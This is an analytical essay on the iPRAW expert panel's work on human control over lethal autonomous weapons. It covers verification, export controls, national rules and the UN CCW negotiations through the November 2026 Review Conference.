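*Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* (Kallenborn, 2025) proposes checking after the event, using methods from drone forensics. Investigators might recover data from a wreck and compare it with other evidence of how the drone was operating. But an explosion may destroy that data, and the victims' side may never obtain the wreck.

States could also keep their own records of each attack. The control station would store what the operator saw, what order followed and when, and then compute a short digital fingerprint of the file. To protect military secrets, the state would deposit only the fingerprint with an international body. If someone later questioned the attack, the state would show investigators the file, and they would check that it still produced the same fingerprint. This method can detect changes made to a file after the deposit, but not attacks that nobody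 recorded.

A treaty is possible even with weak verification. The CCW's protocol on blinding lasers, for example, has no inspectors. But blinding lasers were of limited use to most armies, whereas autonomy lets a drone continue its attack when the enemy jams the radio link. States would therefore be more tempted to cheat on limits to autonomy, so Dickow had good reason to ask the German government to fund research on verifying human control.

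### Export controls

A country can comply with a treaty at home and still sell weapons to buyers who do not. A manufacturer can install a good interface and a stop button, but the seller cannot guarantee how much control people will exercise once the weapon is in use, as iPRAW explained in April 2020. The buyer may change the software or give one operator fifty drones to supervise. The panel feared that the spread of such weapons would erode a CCW protocol, especially one that left implementation and verification to each state.

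It examined four groups of supplier states. The Wassenaar Arrangement covers conventional arms and dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) covers delivery systems for weapons of mass destruction, the Australia Group covers what goes into chemical and biological weapons, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group covers nuclear technology. Each group agrees on lists, which its members write into their national export laws.

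The lists work best for physical objects with measurable properties such as range, weight or payload. All four regimes cover hardware and mention software, but none had addressed software as what makes a weapon autonomous. None dealt with the know-how for designing autonomous functions or specifically mentioned the labelled data that developers use to train recognition systems.

As an example, the table applies the panel's categories to the parts of a civilian drone that someone turns into an autonomous weapon with freely available software.

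| Part | What export controls can do |
|---|---|
| Airframe and motors | Lists cover drones above certain performance limits, but many consumer models fall below them |
| Camera and processor | Lists cover some advanced types, but ordinary ones are in phones and cars everywhere |
| Recognition software | Wassenaar's software controls exempt programs in the public domain, and anyone can download this one |
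| Training images | The lists do not name them specifically, and a developer can collect many from public sources |
| Skill in assembling the system | Rules on technical assistance may apply to listed weapons, but hardly to general programming skills |
| Explosive charge | Arms controls apply, but the buyer may already have explosives |

No single part of this drone is distinctive enough to ban, and the autonomous function appears only when someone combines the parts. The panel considered defining the controlled item by that function, but admitted that functions are difficult to define and verify. It also saw promise in the Australia Group's catch-all clause, which requires an exporter to get a licence even for an unlisted item if there is reason to think it will go into a forbidden weapon. A similar clause for LAWS would cover a company that knows its customer's plans, but not a shop that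 sells a drone to a stranger.

Membership also limits the regimes. China and Israel both export military drones, but China belongs to only one of the four regimes, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and Israel belongs to none. Russia belongs to Wassenaar, the panel's preferred forum, and can block changes to its lists because they require consensus, as decisions in the GGE do.

For software, iPRAW suggested that developers could publish recognition programs under a licence that requires users to document what they do with them and ensure human oversight. A commission drawn from government, industry and research could supervise the scheme. The panel called this "quite challenging", given how the open-source community handles "ethical" licences. A licence is enforceable mainly through the courts, which would not deter an army that uses the code in secret, and a new licence does not apply to copies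 already downloaded under the old one. In 2021, iPRAW cited a preliminary study by Cheng Lin and AJung Moon, an original member of the panel, that found open-source licensing inadequate for this purpose.

The panel concluded that export controls could complement arms control but not replace it. It recommended extending the existing export control regimes and making human control a criterion in licensing decisions. These recommendations seem right for complete weapons and specialised components, where the authorities know the seller and can ask about the buyer, but export controls would achieve very little for the drone in the illustration.

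### What five governments had on their books

Countries would need national law to implement any international rule, so in August 2021 iPRAW published a survey of the rules in China, Japan, Russia, the United States, and Germany together with the European Union. Its researchers used only unclassified sources in the countries' own languages and found few rules that addressed LAWS directly.

| Case | Weapon reviews | Other rules or policies bearing on LAWS |
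|---|---|---|
| China | Public rules on testing do not refer to Article 36 | AI principles of 2019 call for safety and controllability |
| Japan | The government says it conducts them | The defence ministry says it does not develop equipment that the law forbids |
| Russia | A 2012 law governs tests of prototypes | Standards for developers include compliance with IHL |
| United States | Pentagon directives require them, although the country has not ratified Additional Protocol I | Directive 3000.09 deals specifically with autonomy in weapons |
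| Germany and the EU | Germany set up a formal procedure in 2015 and 2016 | The European Defence Fund excludes weapons without human control over critical functions |

Some of China's military regulations are classified, so the researchers could not tell whether China had a rule on Article 36 reviews. The selection also left out Israel, South Korea and Turkey, which all make weapons with autonomous functions. The finding that few rules existed is therefore more reliable as a description of what these governments had published than of what their armed forces did.

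The survey also found a gap between civilian and military policy. All five cases had AI strategies, but those of Japan and Germany dealt only with civilian uses, and the European Commission's proposed AI law exempted systems made exclusively for military purposes. The EU kept a military exemption when it adopted the law in 2024. Russia wanted favourable conditions for exporting its AI and robotics, with restrictions only where national security was directly at stake. China's new export law covered "technical information and other data", but its drafters had not adopted a suggestion to name source code and algorithms.

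Companies had also made promises. The survey mentions Google's 2018 pledge, made after protests by its employees, not to build AI for weapons. Google dropped that pledge in February 2025. Voluntary commitments appealed to iPRAW partly because they can be introduced quickly, but they can be abandoned just as quickly.

The most important change to the rules in the survey came in January 2023, when the Pentagon replaced Directive 3000.09. The new version still requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each attack. It added a link to the department's ethical principles for AI and created a working group to support the review process. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding, though the deputy secretary of defense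 can waive this review for urgent military need.

It also applies only to weapons. SIPRI's *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) recommends that policy on autonomous weapons take account of the risks they share with other uses of AI in decisions about force. Software that only recommends targets to an officer is one such use.

The American rule comes closer to iPRAW's control by design than anything else in the survey, but it leaves officials to decide what level of judgment is appropriate. A future secretary of defense could also rewrite it without a vote in Congress. iPRAW had cited this kind of uncertainty as a reason for international norms, which would leave less to national discretion and make the rules less vulnerable to changes in national policy.

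## How the panel's work entered the UN talks, and what came of it

Only states take decisions in the GGE, but iPRAW could publish papers before a session, hold events for delegates in Geneva, and speak when the chair gave the floor to outside organisations.

### Reaching the delegates

The panel timed many of its papers to the GGE's calendar. The second, third and fifth reports were ready for the sessions of November 2017, April 2018 and August 2019, and *Building Blocks* appeared shortly before the first of the three sessions in 2021.

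iPRAW presented its third report at a side event on 9 April 2018, the opening day of the spring session. Digital Watch reported that Dickow described a range of options. At the top, the operator checks the situation often and has to act before an attack can start. Dahlmann described the bottom, boxed autonomy, in which the machine follows preset failure modes if it detects a problem. Michael Biontino, the German ambassador, closed the event by warning that computer methods depend on data quality and can fail, and said this made human judgment crucial in the targeting cycle.

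Biontino's remarks closely match the panel's second report. But Germany was funding the panel, so the remarks are poor evidence that the event changed anyone's mind. Digital Watch's account includes no response from any other government.

The panel's statement to the GGE, with its example of the two defensive systems, dates from 2019. The printed text gives no month, but March is much more likely than August. The speaker looked back on two years of work, and the panel had started in March 2017. The speaker also mentioned terms that delegates had used over the past few days, which fits the five-day March session better than the two-day August one.

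In the statement, iPRAW also told delegates that a majority of states already agreed on the relevance of human control. The panel was trying to define that principle more precisely and did not present it as its own discovery. It noted that delegates had been using its terms or "similar" ones, which leaves open whether they had taken them from the panel.

In February 2020, Dahlmann presented the reasoning behind the panel's fifth report at a seminar Brazil hosted in Rio. Speakers from the British organisation Article 36 and the Japanese foreign ministry also took part. The pandemic soon stopped most travel, and the GGE met only once that year.

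It is harder to trace how states responded to the 2021 recommendations, because GGE reports usually summarise a debate without crediting ideas to anyone outside the talks, and the group did not agree on a report for 2021.

### Who took up the panel's ideas?

The clearest public response came from the academics of ICRAC, who told the GGE in March 2019 that they welcomed the panel's distinction between control by design and control in use. Peter Asaro, who delivered the statement, was one of the panel's original members, so he was close to the people who drew the distinction and may have been one of them.

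ICRAC also gave the terms a stricter meaning. For iPRAW, control by design meant building a weapon so that people can control it, while ICRAC wanted a design that makes the weapon incapable of operating without meaningful human control. A drone with an excellent control station and a switch for fully autonomous attack would fail ICRAC's test, but it could pass iPRAW's if procedures kept the switch off.

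Asaro then proposed three conditions for control. A commander must be aware of the situation in the target area and able to react to changes, must think actively about each attack and have enough time to do so, and must have a way to stop the attack quickly. These conditions resemble the panel's situational understanding and option to intervene, but they cannot have come from iPRAW, because ICRAC had put almost the same conditions to the CCW in 2014, three years before the panel existed. Asaro himself remarked in 2019 that he was repeating himself.

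Other parts of the concept are just as old. Article 36 had promoted the term "meaningful human control" since 2013. The Pentagon's 2012 directive already required interfaces that trained operators could readily understand, with feedback on the system's state and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. These requirements make up much of what iPRAW later called control by design. In 2018 Amandeep Gill, the Indian diplomat who then chaired the GGE, used a diagram showing where people can influence a weapon, from political direction before development to assessment after use. Britain submitted a paper on human control that year, and the Netherlands and others followed in 2019.

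Shared ideas are therefore weak evidence of the panel's influence. A government paper that cited iPRAW would be much better evidence, and so would the use of the panel's more unusual vocabulary, such as "boxed autonomy" or the pairing of control by design with control in use. Neither appears in the GGE's 2019 guiding principles. That doesn't rule out influence, since a diplomat may have used an argument from a report without citing it. But beyond ICRAC's statement, there is no firm basis for saying that the panel changed a position or put a phrase into an agreed text.

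### The panel and its funder

Germany's position was close to the panel's from the start, and here too the panel may have taken ideas from the government rather than supplied them. Germany told the CCW's informal meeting in 2015 that it would not accept a machine deciding on life and death without any possibility of human intervention. Two years later its foreign ministry funded the panel, which made human intervention one of its two basic requirements. The ministry may have chosen experts who already agreed with it, or the experts may have reached a conclusion that was common at the time.

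Both wanted to keep the talks in the CCW and to agree on general principles instead of a separate rule for every weapon. In its March 2019 statement, ICRAC supported what it described as Germany's goal, a shared understanding of human control that would apply to all weapons regardless of context.

Germany and iPRAW differed over how quickly to make the law binding. Germany's 2018 coalition agreement rejected autonomous weapons beyond human control and called for outlawing them worldwide, but in Geneva in 2017, Germany and France had proposed a political declaration, to be followed by a code of conduct. German diplomats saw this as a step that the military powers might accept. iPRAW also kept several legal forms open, but it gave more attention to a binding protocol, including how inspectors might verify compliance.

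Dahlmann and Dickow were more critical under their own names. In their 2019 SWP study, they urged the German government to define what it meant by human control. Without a definition, Germany could call for control in Geneva while leaving its own armed forces and arms industry unsure what to build. Dickow gave the Bundestag much the same advice that year, but Germany was not obliged to follow it.

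In July 2022, Germany joined Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden in proposing that states outlaw lethal weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and regulate other autonomous weapons. The panel's test was whether human control was *sufficient*. A gun whose supervisor has two seconds to stop each shot is not completely outside human control, so the proposed ban would not cover it, but the panel could well have found the control insufficient. The proposal would still require "appropriate" control over such a gun, and states would then argue over what that word means.

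### Principles in 2019 and deadlock in 2021

In August 2019 the GGE agreed on eleven guiding principles, which the CCW's members endorsed that November. Ten came from the previous year's report. The new one was that "human-machine interaction" should ensure that the use of a weapon complies with international law. This interaction may take different forms at different stages of the weapon's life, and how much is needed depends on the operational context and the weapon's characteristics.

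iPRAW could agree with the emphasis on context and on the whole life of a weapon. But interaction is a much weaker word than control, since pressing a button after glancing at a screen is also interaction. The principles do require people to remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, and they place the weapons within a chain of human command and control. They do not require that anyone understand the situation at the target or be able to stop the attack.

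Many states hoped that the CCW's Sixth Review Conference, in December 2021, would turn these principles into a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Russia, India and the United States were among the states that opposed a binding instrument, and any one of them could block it. The conference gave the GGE ten more days of meetings in 2022 to consider proposals and "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". iPRAW's project ended that June, a month before the second of the year's two sessions.

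Supporters of a treaty also turned to the UN General Assembly, which votes by majority. In December 2023 it adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4. A second, a year later, led to informal consultations in New York in May 2025. The 2025 resolution called on the CCW's members to complete the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiation", according to Stop Killer Robots (2025). Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that 163 countries voted for a further resolution on 29 October 2026. These votes show how isolated the opponents are, but the resolutions create no legal obligations, and the opponents include countries that build the weapons.

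### Three years of drafting

In 2023 the CCW's members gave the GGE a more concrete task, which was to formulate by consensus "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, introduced a draft in 2024 and revised it after each round of talks. In September 2025 Brazil, speaking for 42 countries, called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

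The final version, which the GGE adopted on 4 September 2026, describes LAWS by their functions, as the ICRC had done ten years earlier. The system must be able to identify, select and engage a target with lethal results "without intervention by a human being operating the system", as quoted in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The GGE's *Rolling text* of December 2025 had a similar description.

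iPRAW had advised the GGE to describe human control instead of autonomy. The GGE did both, and here its approach is the clearer one. Because the panel counted only weapons without sufficient control as LAWS, a rule requiring human control over LAWS would contradict itself. With a functional description, the GGE can count an automatic missile interceptor as a LAWS and then ask what control it needs.

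Just before adoption, the chair, In den Bosch, recorded two understandings that settle points the panel and its critics had raised. The first was that a system is judged by what it can do, whatever its designers intended, so an owner could not exclude a weapon that can kill by saying it is only for disabling vehicles. The second distinguished a particular formation that military personnel have identified from a category within which the system picks its own targets. According to a United Nations transcript, a weapon that picks targets within a category still counts as a LAWS. Dahlmann had drawn the same distinction for the Rio seminar.

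### What the final session removed

The draft that reached the last session had much in common with iPRAW's work. Paragraph 36 required human judgment and control, which Human Rights Watch (2026) described as comprising oversight by a responsible chain of command, limits on the weapon's operation, assurance that only a person could change the target or mission parameters, and the ability to deactivate the weapon. In supporting the draft, the ICRC (2026) noted that another paragraph required states to ensure that the weapon's operation was predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable.

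Much of this disappeared within a week. *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in the South Korean weekly Hankyoreh 21 (한겨레21), compares the June draft with the final report. The GGE removed the words "predictable", "reliable", "traceable" and "explainable", and a ban on using LAWS when people cannot anticipate and limit the effects of an attack as humanitarian law requires. It also removed a limit on the number of engagements, a duty to review a weapon again after changes to its targeting functions, and a rule against producing or transferring LAWS that nobody could use lawfully.

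Russia, India and Israel objected that terms such as explainability were unclear. Turkey added that absolute predictability was unrealistic for systems that learn, and Pakistan replied that nobody was asking for absolute predictability. Israel also argued that the law requires a reasonable assessment of harm from the information available, and that surprises are common on the battlefield. Commanders do act on incomplete information, but the deleted ban required only the foresight that humanitarian law already requires. The ICRC had read it as restating the existing prohibition on indiscriminate weapons and attacks. The United States called it redundant because another clause already required states to use LAWS in line with international law.

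Delegations also disagreed about a change in word order. The June draft had "human judgment and control", and the final report has "control and human judgment". Portugal and Pakistan were among those who wanted the original, because the new order could be read to allow a machine to exercise control. Greece also preferred the original but accepted the change because the text made clear that people exercise control, according to a United Nations transcript. Greece's reading is sensible, but a government that wants more freedom can now use the ambiguity.

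Pakistan had earlier given an explanation of the two terms that was very close to iPRAW's concept. Judgment meant deciding whether a target is lawful, whether the harm to civilians would be excessive and whether feasible precautions have been taken. Control meant the power to act on that judgment by starting, changing or stopping an attack. In iPRAW's concept, the operator needs situational understanding to make the judgment and the option to intervene to act on it.

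The table compares iPRAW's requirements with the texts of 2026.

| iPRAW's requirement | Draft of summer 2026 | Final report, September 2026 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control as the basis of any rule | Human judgment and control | Control and human judgment | Matches in principle, with looser wording |
| An operator who understands the situation and why the weapon produced a result | Predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable operation | People must be able to understand the weapon's use and expected effects, but the four terms are gone | Weaker |
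| An option to intervene | Ability to deactivate or neutralise the weapon | Not among the deletions that Hankyoreh 21 lists | Probably matches |
| Limits of time and space, in addition to the two requirements above | Limits on target type, scale, time, space and number of engagements | No limit on the number of engagements | Weaker |
| No development, procurement or use of weapons without sufficient control | No production or transfer of LAWS that nobody could use lawfully | Clause deleted, though use must still comply with international law | Missing for development and procurement |

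The deletion of the clause on mission parameters is less certain. Hankyoreh 21 counts it among the deletions, but a few hours before adoption, Turkey was still interpreting a paragraph 36(d) on that subject as allowing autonomous functions within parameters that a person had authorised beforehand. That reading would permit boxed autonomy. The GGE may have removed the clause that evening or kept it in a reduced form.

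Even where the wording matches, its meaning depends on how states interpret it. Turkey declared that the references to control and human judgment set no standard beyond existing humanitarian law and do not require constant direct control. iPRAW did not call for constant direct control either, but it wanted the operator to remain aware of the situation during the operation. Russia went further the following week. In the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, its delegate calls human control important for compliance with the law but wants to leave its forms and methods to each state, and a rule on those terms would not require Russia to change any of its weapons.

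The list of operational limits also looks more like the SIPRI and Red Cross scheme than like iPRAW's two requirements. The GGE's 2023 report already included limits on targets, duration and area. The overlap in the table is therefore evidence that some of the panel's ideas lasted, but not that states took them from the panel.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

Austria complained that a few delegations had forced important deletions at the last minute, but like most supporters of a treaty it accepted the report as a basis for negotiations. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) took the same view. The text was weak but still useful, because Russia, China and the United States had all let it pass, and the next stage would need their consent too.

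Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then proposed going straight to a treaty, with 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year, according to Løvold (2026), in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*. On 23 October, Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee at the Review Conference, proposed a slower schedule, with 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028 and a draft protocol in 2028.

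The conference opened on 16 November 2026 and ran over into Saturday, 21 November. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that states agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules. Activists blamed Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's high representative for disarmament, called the result a "significant achievement" but conceded that one could see the glass as half empty.

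The 2021 conference had given the GGE a similar task, but states now have an agreed list of elements to work from and a date, which is more than they had when iPRAW closed. Decisions still require consensus, so any one state can again block a treaty in 2028.
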